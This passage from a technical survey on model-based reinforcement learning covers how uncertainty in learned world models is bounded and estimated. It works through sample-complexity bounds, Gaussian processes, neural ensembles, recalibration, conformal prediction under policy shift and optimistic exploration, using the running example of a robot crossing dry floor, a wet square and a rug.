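No robot could collect that much data, but learning may not require it. Weissman's inequality accounts for little of the overestimate: if the 10 next states are equally likely, the L1 error after 1,000 samples averages about 0.076, roughly half the bound. Most of the overestimate comes from combining two worst cases that do not occur together. The L1 error tends to be largest when many next states are about equally likely, whereas the error in value is largest in the two-state example, where a single slip ends all reward.

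Suppose the robot has tried to stay in the rewarding state 1,000 times without slipping, so its model predicts no slips. If the true slip probability were 0.07, the chance of seeing no slips in 1,000 tries would be about 10⁻³². At 95% confidence, these tries rule out any slip probability above 0.003, which limits the error in value to 23 instead of 87. An agent that relied only on the L1 bound would still consider a slip probability of 0.07 plausible. If it planned for the worst case, it would value the state at 12.5, although the true value is at least 77.

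The worst case also requires the errors at all pairs to push the value in the same direction, whereas sampling errors at different pairs are independent and partly cancel. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take this into account. For any fixed policy, they prove that a number of samples per pair proportional to

1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

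times a logarithmic factor, is enough to predict its value to within ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this ratio is 10,000. The L1 argument has (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator, which makes the ratio 1,000,000, and it also multiplies by the number of next states. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so 10,000 is not an actual sample count.

Li and colleagues show that a similar number of samples is enough to find a policy within ε of the best if the planner adds tiny random amounts to the rewards to break ties. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. An agent can therefore find a good policy with fewer samples than its model has parameters, before it can estimate the transition probabilities accurately. The proof assumes a simulator that returns independent samples of any state-action pair on request, whereas a robot that has to drive to each square collects data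 much less evenly.

### Bounding the error in value directly

The telescoping identity needs only the expected value of the next state. For a fixed value function V, this is a single average, so its error bound does not have to cover 2^S events. If the next states' values can differ by up to 100, the total variation bound allows an error of 7.0 in the expected value after 1,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to V allows 4.3. Bernstein's inequality improves on both when the values vary little:

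| E_P̂[V] − E_P[V] | ≤ √( 2 Var(V) ln(2/α) / n ) + b ln(2/α) / (3n),

where Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value and b is the range of possible values. If the standard deviation is 1, the bound is 0.21. This is common in practice, because one step rarely changes a robot's prospects much.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built an exploration method on this inequality for tasks that last H steps. The method adds a margin to the estimated value of each action, with two leading terms:

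√( 8L Var(V̂) / n ) + 14HL / (3n),

where L is a logarithm that accounts for all states, actions and time steps. The inequality requires a V that does not depend on the data. The true optimal value function meets this condition, but the agent does not know it and has to use its own estimate V̂, computed from the same data. A third term in the margin covers the difference.

The variances over a whole task also sum to the variance of the return, which is at most H², so the standard deviations at the individual steps sum to at most H^1.5. An agent that knew only that each value lies between 0 and H would have to allow for a sum of order H². Since the number of samples needed grows with the square of this sum, the smaller bound reduces that number from order H⁴ to order H³. This is the same saving as between (1 − γ)⁴ and (1 − γ)³ above.

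### Linear features

A table of counts treats every pair separately, so 1,000 drives across one square tell the robot nothing about the next. A linear model transfers what it learns between pairs. Let y be the distance by which a one-metre move falls short, and assume that y = θ·φ(s, a) plus noise. Here φ is a known vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ is a vector of unknown weights. Regression with a small penalty on large weights gives the estimate

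θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢ yᵢ, with Λ = I + Σ φᵢ φᵢᵀ.

The matrix Λ records how much data the robot has in each direction of feature space. With probability at least 1 − α, the true weights lie in the *confidence ellipsoid*

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β², with β = m + σ √( 2 ln(1/α) + d ln(1 + n/d) ),

where m is an assumed limit on the length of θ and σ is the noise level. (The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.) For any new move, the error in the predicted shortfall is then at most β times u = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ). Earlier algorithms already used confidence sets for linear models, and *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derived tighter ones. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) gives the radius above for σ = 1.

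Suppose the robot's two features are the share of a move that crosses bare floor and the share that crosses a rug. After 100 moves on bare floor, Λ has the entries 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With σ = 0.1 metres and m = 1, β is 1.37. The error bound is 0.14 metres for another move on bare floor and 1.37 metres for a move on the rug. The rug bound adds no information because it is looser than the limit of 1 that the robot assumed from the start. If every state-action pair has its own feature, u becomes 1/√(1 + n(s, a)), where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried that pair, and the ellipsoid reduces to a count-based bound.

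A *linear-mixture model* applies the same idea to whole distributions. It assumes that the true transition distribution is a weighted sum of d known ones, P = θ₁P₁ + … + θ_dP_d. For example, a manufacturer might supply simulators for dry, wet and carpeted floors, and the real floor might behave like a blend of the three. The expected value of the next state is then linear in θ, so the agent can estimate the weights by regressing the observed V(s′) on the simulators' predictions of it. Here the noise level σ has a known upper bound, which is half the range of V. The agent may use a V computed from earlier data, but it has to fix V before it sees the next outcome.

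### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* model replaces the list of features with a *kernel* k(z, z′), a function that specifies how similar the outcomes at two inputs should be. In a world model, an input z is a state-action pair. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use one such model for each coordinate of the next state. From n recorded inputs with outcomes y, it computes a posterior mean μ and a posterior standard deviation u:

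μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

u(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z),

where k(z) lists the similarities between z and the recorded inputs, and K contains the similarities among the recorded inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel, similarity falls off with distance like a bell curve, and the width of the curve is called the length scale. Suppose u is 1 everywhere before there are any data. After a single observation with noise of 0.1, u is 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away.

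By itself, u is an uncertainty estimate. The right multiplier turns it into a bound that holds at all inputs at once:

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β u(z), with β = B + √( 2Γ + 2 ln(1/α) ).

Here f is the true function, and B is an assumed limit on its norm, which measures how strongly f varies relative to the variation expected under the kernel. Γ is the *information gain*, ½ ln det(I + K/σ²), which measures how much we learn about f from the observations. The formula has the same form as the linear one, except that the noise level is now included in u and Γ.

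After the single observation above, with B = 1, β is 4.3 and the error bound at the observed input is 0.42. An ordinary 95% Bayesian interval would extend only 0.20 in each direction. The Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time for functions drawn at random from the model's prior, at one input chosen in advance. The wider bound holds for every function whose norm is at most B, no matter how many times the agent checks it.

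The bound is useful only if the maximum information gain Γ grows slowly with the number of observations N. Sukhija and colleagues report that Γ grows in proportion to ln N with a linear kernel and at most as (ln N)^(d+1) with a squared-exponential kernel, where d is the number of state coordinates plus control signals. For a robot with four state coordinates and one control signal, the latter limit is (ln N)^6, which stays above N until N reaches about 24 million. The constant factor is unspecified, but the slow growth may begin only at sample sizes that a robot never reaches.

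The prediction error also bounds the model error in both of the usual distances. If the noise is the same in the model and in reality, the Wasserstein distance is at most |f(z) − μ(z)|. If the noise is also normally distributed, the total variation distance is about 0.4 |f(z) − μ(z)|/σ for small errors. For example, a one-centimetre error gives a total variation distance of 0.04 when the noise has a standard deviation of ten centimetres, but 1 when there is no noise. By a similar argument, Sukhija and colleagues prove that the predicted return plus a weighted sum of u along the rollout is an upper bound on the real return. In theory, the weight λ must be of order √Γ, but in practice they choose it empirically, so the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

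### General model classes and coverage

For a broad class of models, such as a long list of candidate simulators, there may be no formula for the error at each input. The agent can still compare how well the candidates explain the data. Suppose there are M of them and one is the true model. A *maximum-likelihood confidence set* keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ln(2M/α) of the best. With probability at least 1 − α, this set contains the true model, and every model P̂ in it satisfies

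(1/n) Σ TV( P(· | sᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | sᵢ, aᵢ) )² ≤ 3 ln(2M/α) / n,

where the sum runs over the n recorded transitions. The proof considers the square root of the ratio between the probability that a wrong model gives to an outcome and the probability that the true model gives to it. The expected value of this root is below 1, and it is lower the further apart the two models are. Over many transitions the product of the roots shrinks exponentially, so a model with a large average error almost certainly drops out of the set.

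The number of candidate models, M, has little effect on the bound because the bound depends on the logarithm of M. With 1,000 transitions and 95% confidence, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.23 for a million candidates and 0.31 for a trillion. For an infinite class, theorists replace M with the size of a finite grid of models that closely approximates the class.

However, the bound applies to the average error over the data, not to the error at each point. With a million candidate models and 1,000 transitions, the average squared error can be as high as 0.05. So a model can stay in the set even if it is completely wrong about a state-action pair that makes up less than 5% of the data. The likelihood contains no information about pairs that do not occur in the data, so *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues,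 2026) treats the maximum-likelihood model as undefined for those pairs.

An assumption about *coverage* has to fill this gap. Suppose a policy visits no pair more than C times as often as the data do. The average squared error along the policy's path is then at most C times the average on the data, and the telescoping identity gives

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ( γ/(1 − γ)² ) √( 3C ln(2M/α) / n ).

With a million candidates, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, predicting the return to within 10 takes about 51 million transitions. This is the total across all state-action pairs, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. With C = 10, it takes ten times as many transitions. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

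Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds that in nearly all guarantees of this kind, the required number of samples is roughly a coverage factor C, times the complexity of the model class, times a power of the horizon, divided by ε². Steier calls C a *concentrability coefficient*. When it is infinite, no amount of data can guarantee an improved policy without further assumptions.

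An agent that can still act can improve its coverage, but this may take a long time. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that an agent may need many samples even when its model class contains the true model. For example, if a combination lock opens for exactly one sequence of 20 left or right turns, there are about a million candidate models, though the natural logarithm of that number is only 14. Each failed attempt eliminates just one candidate, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Meanwhile, nearly all the candidates predict the recorded data almost perfectly.

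### How the assumptions can fail

The linear and Gaussian process bounds assume that the true model lies in the chosen class. The error bound u depends on where the agent has taken measurements but not on what it observed there. If the class is wrong, u therefore keeps shrinking around a wrong prediction, and surprising outcomes don't widen it. For instance, the robot's behaviour may change abruptly at the edge of a rug. No function with a jump has a finite norm under a continuous kernel, so no choice of the norm limit B makes the error bound valid for such a floor.

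Steier warns that linear bounds give misleading confidence when applied to arbitrary features from a neural network. The survey recommends fitting value functions to data from a random policy and measuring how badly they violate the Bellman equation on held-out data. If the violations grow with the horizon, the linear class does not fit. Counting observed transitions requires the weakest assumption about the transition probabilities, but it can also fail if the state omits a relevant variable. For example, if the chance of slipping depends on a battery charge that the state omits, the observed frequency converges to an average of the slip rates across the battery levels in the data.

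**The noise level is known.** Bounds based on counts don't need this assumption, because the outcomes are always 0 or 1. For sensor readings and positions, the noise level σ must be assumed or estimated. Sukhija and colleagues assume it is known in their proofs, though their algorithm can learn it from data. If the assumed σ is half the true value, the noise term in the linear β is half as large as it should be.

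The guarantee requires a known bound B on the function's norm. No finite set of measurements can establish B, because the function could have a narrow spike between any two of them, so the value has to come from knowledge of the physical system. Setting B too high makes the error bound wider than necessary, and setting it too low invalidates the guarantee.

Weissman's inequality assumes a fixed number of independent samples, but a learning agent uses earlier outcomes to decide what to try next. Suppose the robot on the wet square keeps testing the move south until it first slips, then never tries that move again. The true success rate is 0.8, but the observed rate averages 0.60 because every series of tests ends with a failure.

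One remedy is to make the bound hold at every step simultaneously. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) does this by letting the bound fail at step t with probability proportional to 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the total chance of failure stays small even over an unlimited number of steps.

The linear bounds use a more efficient argument, which *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) sketches. The argument constructs a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected value never rises, whatever the agent chooses to measure. The probability that this quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds even if the agent's choices depend on everything it has seen so far, as long as the noise in the next measurement remains unpredictable.

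This protection widens the interval only modestly. For a single average, the inequality in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) has the factor ln(√(1 + n)/α) where a bound for one fixed sample size has ln(2/α). At n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, this makes the interval about a third wider. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) uses a version of Weissman's inequality by Boone (2024) that also holds at every sample size. A suitable inequality can therefore handle adaptive data collection, but justifying the other three assumptions requires knowledge from outside the data.

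### Bounds for latent models

None of the bounds so far covers the encoder of a latent model. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive finite-sample bounds for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), latent models trained to predict the next latent vector without reconstructing the observation. Each vector has k numbers, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final vector is close to the vector of a goal observation. The planner's regret is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal minus the probability of reaching it with the planner's actions.

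For a plan of T steps, Cui and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most 2T c₃ √R. R measures the error of the encoder and predictor in reproducing how often one observation follows another, and c₃ depends on how unevenly the observations are distributed. R has two parts. The approximation error shrinks as k, the length of the encoder's vector, increases, because a longer vector can capture more of the structure. The sample error shrinks with more data but grows with k. Predicting the raw observation is the extreme case, with no approximation error and the largest sample error.

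The proof assumes that the outputs of the encoder and predictor are bounded and that goals are equally likely on average under every action. It also assumes training with a particular loss, plus an extra term that keeps the encoder from mapping all observations to the same vector. For plans of more than one step, the environment must also be deterministic, which excludes the wet square.

The finite-sample version also contains a constant that does not shrink with more data. It equals 2 minus an average of products of two probabilities, so it is at least 1. Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The multi-step bound therefore guarantees nothing about a particular planner, however much data is available. It is more useful for describing how the error depends on k. In the experiments, predicting latent vectors was more robust than predicting raw observations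 when parts of the observation were unpredictable, which fits the proposed trade-off.

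## How is uncertainty estimated when the model is a neural network?

Most learned world models are neural networks, and the proved bounds carry over to them only in forms too weak to use. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, state the condition that a planner would need. The error bound for Gaussian processes,

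|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β u(s, a),

has to hold for the network's own prediction μ and uncertainty estimate u, for all states and actions at once and at every stage of learning. Neural networks do not meet this condition in general.

The linear proof fails because it assumes features fixed before the data is collected. A neural network learns its features from the data, and it may learn features that don't distinguish a rug from bare floor. The maximum-likelihood confidence set does apply to networks, but it is very large. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. The bound on the average squared error, 3 ln(2M/α)/n, stays above 1, its trivial limit, until the agent has recorded about 67 million transitions. More refined ways of counting networks lower this figure, but the set still contains networks that fit the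 data and make arbitrary predictions on the rug, and training finds only one network in the set. Practical methods therefore compute a u(s, a) that takes little compute and leave the inequality unproved.

### Probabilistic ensembles

The most common method is the *probabilistic ensemble*. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell developed it as a general prediction method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Chua, Calandra and colleagues used it to build a planner called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018).

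Each network in the ensemble outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the next state. Training minimises the sum, over the recorded transitions, of

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

where y is the recorded outcome. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, up to constants. The second term penalises errors more heavily when σ is small, and the first penalises a large σ. For a given input, the best σ² is the average squared error. On the wet square, where a move covers 1 metre with probability 0.8 and 0 metres otherwise, the best values are μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4. The spread is right, but the centre is an outcome that never occurs, as on the patch of ice. A normal distribution suits only noise with a single peak.

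Whether a network's predicted variances reflect the noise in the environment depends on the loss used to train it. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. The code samples a prediction from the network's output distribution and minimises its squared distance from the recorded state. On average this loss is (y − μ)² + σ², where y is the recorded state and μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. It is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the environment is, so the predicted variances shrink towards zero. RWM-U's reward penalty does not use these variances.

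The networks also have to differ from one another. In PETS, each of the five networks trains on its own *bootstrap sample*, n transitions drawn with replacement from the n recorded ones, so each misses about 37% of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead trained every network on all the data and varied only the random initial weights and the order of the examples. In their experiments, bootstrap sampling made the results worse.

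Where data are plentiful, training brings all the networks in the ensemble towards the same prediction. Where data are scarce, their predictions depend on their initial weights and on which transitions each was trained on, so they tend to differ. This disagreement is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A single network's σ cannot replace it because σ takes arbitrary values far from the data, as Chua and colleagues point out.

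Five networks take about five times as much computation as one to train and run, although they can run in parallel. RWM-U reduces this by giving its five members a shared recurrent network and separate output layers. Singh notes that such members can disagree only about information that the shared network passes on. If that network drops the difference between rug and floor, all five members make the same prediction.

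### Splitting the variance

Suppose five networks predict how far a one-metre move will take the robot. The robot has often driven on dry floor and on the wet square, but never on the rug. The five predicted means are evenly spaced on each surface, from 0.98 to 1.02 metres on dry floor, 0.78 to 0.82 on the wet square, and 0.70 to 1.10 on the rug. All five networks predict σ = 0.1 on dry floor and on the rug, and σ = 0.4 on the wet square.

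If the planner picks one of the E networks at random and draws an outcome from it, the variance of that outcome is

(1/E) Σ σᵢ² + (1/E) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first part is the average predicted noise and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the means and stands for epistemic uncertainty. In square metres:

| | Dry floor | Wet square | Rug |
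|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 0.0102 | 0.1602 | 0.0300 |

The wet square has the largest total variance, but nearly all of it is aleatoric noise. On the rug, two thirds of the variance comes from disagreement among the networks. The noise estimate for the rug is also an extrapolation, because the networks had no training data on how much moves vary there.

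### Which number does the planner use?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the quantities that different algorithms compute from an ensemble. For the three surfaces, the main ones come out as follows (the first four in metres):

| Quantity | Dry floor | Wet square | Rug | Mixes in noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.141 | No |
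| Largest pairwise difference of means | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | No |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Square root of total variance | 0.101 | 0.400 | 0.173 | Yes |
| Average pairwise divergence | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.63 | Divides by it |

The largest predicted standard deviation gives the rug the same score as dry floor. A planner that avoided high values would stay away from the wet square, which the model has learned well, and drive over the rug. *MOPO*, an influential algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, still used this quantity with success, probably in part because its benchmark tasks have no noise. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a deterministic environment all error is epistemic, so a learned σ can only reflect how badly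 the network fits. Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty does no harm there, but it would on a real robot with slipping wheels.

The largest pairwise difference between the networks' means leaves out the noise but grows with the size of the ensemble. If the means follow a normal distribution, this difference averages 2.3 standard deviations for five networks and 3.1 for ten, so a penalty weight λ chosen for one ensemble size is wrong for another.

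Divergences compare whole predicted distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the mixture of all of them has no closed formula, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) instead averages a *geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* over all pairs of networks. If two networks predict the same σ, this divergence equals (μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(8σ²). The same difference in means therefore gives a divergence 16 times smaller on the wet square than on dry floor, because the noise variance is 16 times larger there. Total variation also measures an error in the mean relative to the noise. Two other measures, the divergence of one network from the rest and the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods, depend more on accurate predicted variances. Lu and colleagues found that both tracked the true error poorly.

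### Alternatives to ensembles

A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one network. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, treat everything below the output layer as a fixed feature function φ and apply Bayesian linear regression to its output. The predicted variance is

(1 + φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) σ²,

where Λ is the matrix from the linear confidence ellipsoid, now computed from learned features. The 1 stands for noise and the second term for epistemic uncertainty. It costs one matrix product per prediction. The price is that the features and the noise level are single best guesses. If φ is the same for the rug and the floor, the epistemic term is as small on the rug as on the floor. In this version σ is also the same in every state, so the model cannot represent a wet square that is noisier than its surroundings.

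*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units. Repeating the prediction with different selections gives a spread of outcomes, which requires training only one network but running it many times. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues regard the result as an ensemble whose members share weights. They object to interpreting it as a Bayesian posterior when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, since a posterior has to depend on the data. In their tests, ensembles matched or outperformed dropout. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) combines the two methods by running four or five dropout selections for each network in an ensemble, which multiplies the computation needed for planning accordingly.

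The third option is to improve a single model's distribution and use its σ directly. Benechehab and colleagues used an *autoregressive* model, which predicts the coordinates of the next state one at a time, each given the ones before. It can therefore learn, for example, that the sine and cosine of an angle determine each other. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with data from a moderately good policy. The largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 6 percentage points, compared with 23 for an ensemble. Policies trained in the model scored 67 on a scale where a fully trained agent scores 100, compared with 14 for policies trained in the ensemble. The comparison covers one robot and three training runs per model. With data from a random policy, the autoregressive model explained 50% of the variance ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble. The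 autoregressive model is also slower, and nothing ensures that its σ grows far from the data.

### Recalibration

The confidence levels from all of these methods may be wrong. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposed correcting them with held-out data. If the outcome falls inside the model's 99% interval only 90% of the time, the correction relabels that interval as the 90% interval. A monotone function fitted to the held-out transitions makes this correction at every confidence level.

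Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added recalibration to the learning loop. After each round of driving, the agent sets some transitions aside, retrains the model on the rest and uses the held-out ones to refit the correction. On a simulated running task, this matched the best previous method, PETS, with half as much data. They also proved, for discrete outcomes, that a calibrated model gives the correct average of any function of the outcome. This guarantee holds only on average over the inputs in the data. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequencies is therefore also calibrated, even though its predictions are the same for good and bad actions.

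Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that predictions can pass this calibration test perfectly even when their interval widths are random numbers unrelated to the error, because intervals that are too wide offset others that are too narrow. Their stricter definition requires that, among all predictions with a stated standard deviation σ, the mean squared error equals σ². To recalibrate the predictions, they multiply every σ by one constant s, chosen by maximum likelihood, which makes s² the average of (error/σ)² on the held-out data.

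Multiplying every σ by the same constant s cannot correct errors in σ that vary from place to place. Suppose σ is right for the 95% of held-out moves on dry floor and too small by a factor of 4 for the 5% on a rug. Then s² = 0.95 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75, so s is about 1.32. Rescaling makes the dry-floor intervals about a third too wide and leaves the rug intervals too narrow by a factor of about 3. It also leaves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty unchanged, and a disagreement of zero stays zero.

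Rescaling also does not change the shape of the distribution. When Singh rescaled RWM-U's disagreement separately for each prediction horizon, intervals of one standard deviation contained the true value as often as they should, but intervals of two did not. The correction may also need to be an increase or a decrease. RWM-U's disagreement was smaller than its errors even one step ahead, whereas the ensemble that Benechehab and colleagues tested overstated its one-step errors. They suggest that each member's σ was already about right, so adding the variance of the means made the total too large.

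### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any uncertainty estimate into an interval with a proved coverage rate. The agent sets aside n transitions that played no part in training and computes a score for each one, such as

rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(sᵢ, aᵢ)| / u(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Conformal prediction sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q, where 1 − α is the target coverage. The interval for a new transition is μ ± q u, where μ is the model's prediction and u is its uncertainty estimate. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score.

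The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the n old transitions and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. This holds for any network and any kind of noise, even if u is a poor estimate, though a poor u makes the intervals wider than necessary. For a latent world model, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a learned covariance matrix to set only the shape of the error region and the conformal threshold to set its size. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a set of plausible latent distributions in the same way, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the score.

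The guarantee holds on average over inputs. If 5% of moves cross the rug, a 90% interval can miss on all of them and still meet its target. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. The simplest way to cover a whole 50-step rollout is a union bound, which divides the allowed failure rate by 50. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a tighter method that scores whole trajectories. The guarantee applies only to the model as it was at calibration. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) applies a conformal threshold to an ensemble of value estimates that is still training, and so describes the threshold as a global scale factor with no guarantee for individual states.

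### When the policy changes

Once planning has changed the policy, new transitions are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured the effect on a released world model that predicts image features for a robot arm. The study used 192 recorded transitions. Its calibration data came mostly from small movements, while its test distribution favoured large ones, for which the model's errors were larger. Under the strongest shift, intervals designed to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%, although neither the model nor the robot had changed.

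The remedy is to give each calibration score a weight, namely how much more often its state and action occur under the new policy:

w(s, a) = [ d_new(s) / d_old(s) ] × [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ].

Here d is how often a policy visits a state. Coverage returned to 91.0% with the exact weights and to 90.9% with weights learned by a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. In general, errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one the weights imply. The test was favourable because the shift depended on a single known feature and every test transition also occurred in the calibration pool. Estimating how often a new policy will visit each state of a real environment is much harder.

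Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 5 of 100 calibration moves crossed the rug, and the new policy will cross it in half of its moves. The rug scores then carry half of the total weight. If errors are largest on the rug, the 90% threshold for a new move there is set by the single highest score. A 95% interval for that move is infinitely wide. In Mittal and Gupta's test, 500 calibration samples had an effective sample size of only 73 under the strongest shift. Capping each weight at 5 raised the effective sample size but cut coverage to 83.8%. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the weight is infinite, and the guarantee fails for the same reason as the bounds based on coverage.

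The weights correct for a new policy only if the environment responds to each action as before. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does without this assumption. After each real step, the agent compares the outcome with the interval and adjusts the error rate α_t that it uses for the next one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Misses widen the next interval, and hits narrow it slightly. For any sequence of outcomes, the long-run share of misses approaches α. With η = 0.02 and α = 0.1, it is within 5 percentage points after 1,000 steps. This method reacts only after the robot has made the mistakes, so it cannot protect the first crossing of the rug.

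Another approach widens the interval in advance to cover the largest change in the scores that a limited disturbance could cause. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines this method, adversarially robust conformal prediction, with repeated policy updates. The combined method requires a limit on how much each update can change the scores.

### When would an ensemble's number be a bound?

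If the five predictions for a given move were independent, normally distributed and centred on the truth, a 95% confidence interval based on Student's t-distribution would extend 1.4 standard deviations either side of their average, or 0.20 metres on the rug. Real ensembles do not satisfy these assumptions. The networks have the same architecture and learn from the same transitions, so they share errors that averaging does not remove. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues explicitly assume that the ensemble is unbiased and consistent in the region where they trust it. Consistency means that the error vanishes with unlimited data, but it does not bound the error with the data at hand.

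For β u(s, a) to bound the error of the average prediction, the disagreement u(s, a) must be above zero wherever that prediction is wrong, and the ratio of error to disagreement must have a known upper limit β. That limit must hold simultaneously for every state and action the planner might consider, and again after each retraining. Bounding the total variation distance also requires the predicted noise to be accurate, because two distributions with the same mean can still differ.

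Curi and colleagues suggest that recalibration can make a neural network meet their condition. But recalibration corrects how often intervals contain the true outcome on average, while the condition must hold for every input at once. The conformal threshold q is a measured value of β, but its stated probability applies only to one new transition from the calibration distribution. If a planner compares 1,000 such transitions using 90% intervals, about 100 outcomes will fall outside their intervals, and optimisation will favour those that the model overestimates.

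Even a β that is valid on the rug may be useless. Suppose all five networks had extrapolated from bare floor and predicted that the robot would move between 0.98 and 1.02 metres, but the wheels tangle and it does not move. The error would be 1 metre and the disagreement 0.014 metres, so β would have to be at least 71. The same β would give an error bound of 1 metre for every move on dry floor. Held-out data from the floor could not show that β needs to be so large.

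## How does uncertainty about the model guide exploration?

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for opening the combination lock with its 20 left or right turns. If it turns at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A planner with a learned model does no better at first, because the model predicts a reward of 0 for every sequence until the lock has opened once.

If the agent learns only at the end whether an attempt worked, it can do little except try sequences one by one. But if a wrong turn visibly jams the lock until the next attempt, the agent has only 40 facts to learn, because there are two possible turns at each of the 20 positions. Suppose the agent assumes that any turn it has never tried opens the lock at once. Every failed attempt then reveals a new wrong turn. Only 20 turns are wrong, so the lock opens by the 21st attempt. If the agent also knows that exactly one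 turn is right at each position, it needs 11 attempts on average.

### Why optimism has low regret

*Optimism* means planning as if the most favourable plausible model were true. As in model exploitation, the agent probably overestimates the return of the plan it picks, but if it can keep acting, it soon corrects the error. The robot that has never driven over the rug predicts a return of 0.59 for the direct route and 0.48 for the detour. If the rug tangles its wheels, the robot loses the 0.48 it would have got from the detour on that trip, updates its model and takes the detour from then on.

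Underestimates of a route's value last longer than overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts a tangle on a harmless rug, a robot that trusts the model takes the detour every time and never collects the data that would correct the error. It loses 0.11 per trip, so after five trips it has lost more than it would have in one failed test of the rug.

*Regret* is the sum of such losses over all episodes, where the loss in episode k is J(π*) − J(π_k). Suppose the confidence set contains the true model, and let J̃_k be the highest return that any policy achieves in any model in the set. J̃_k is at least J(π*), because the true model and the best policy are among the options. For the policy π_k that the agent picks this way,

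J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ J̃_k − J(π_k).

The right-hand side compares one policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. The telescoping identity rewrites this difference as a sum of one-step model errors along the path the agent takes in the real environment. The agent can therefore lose return only by visiting states and actions where its model is uncertain, and every such visit adds data there.

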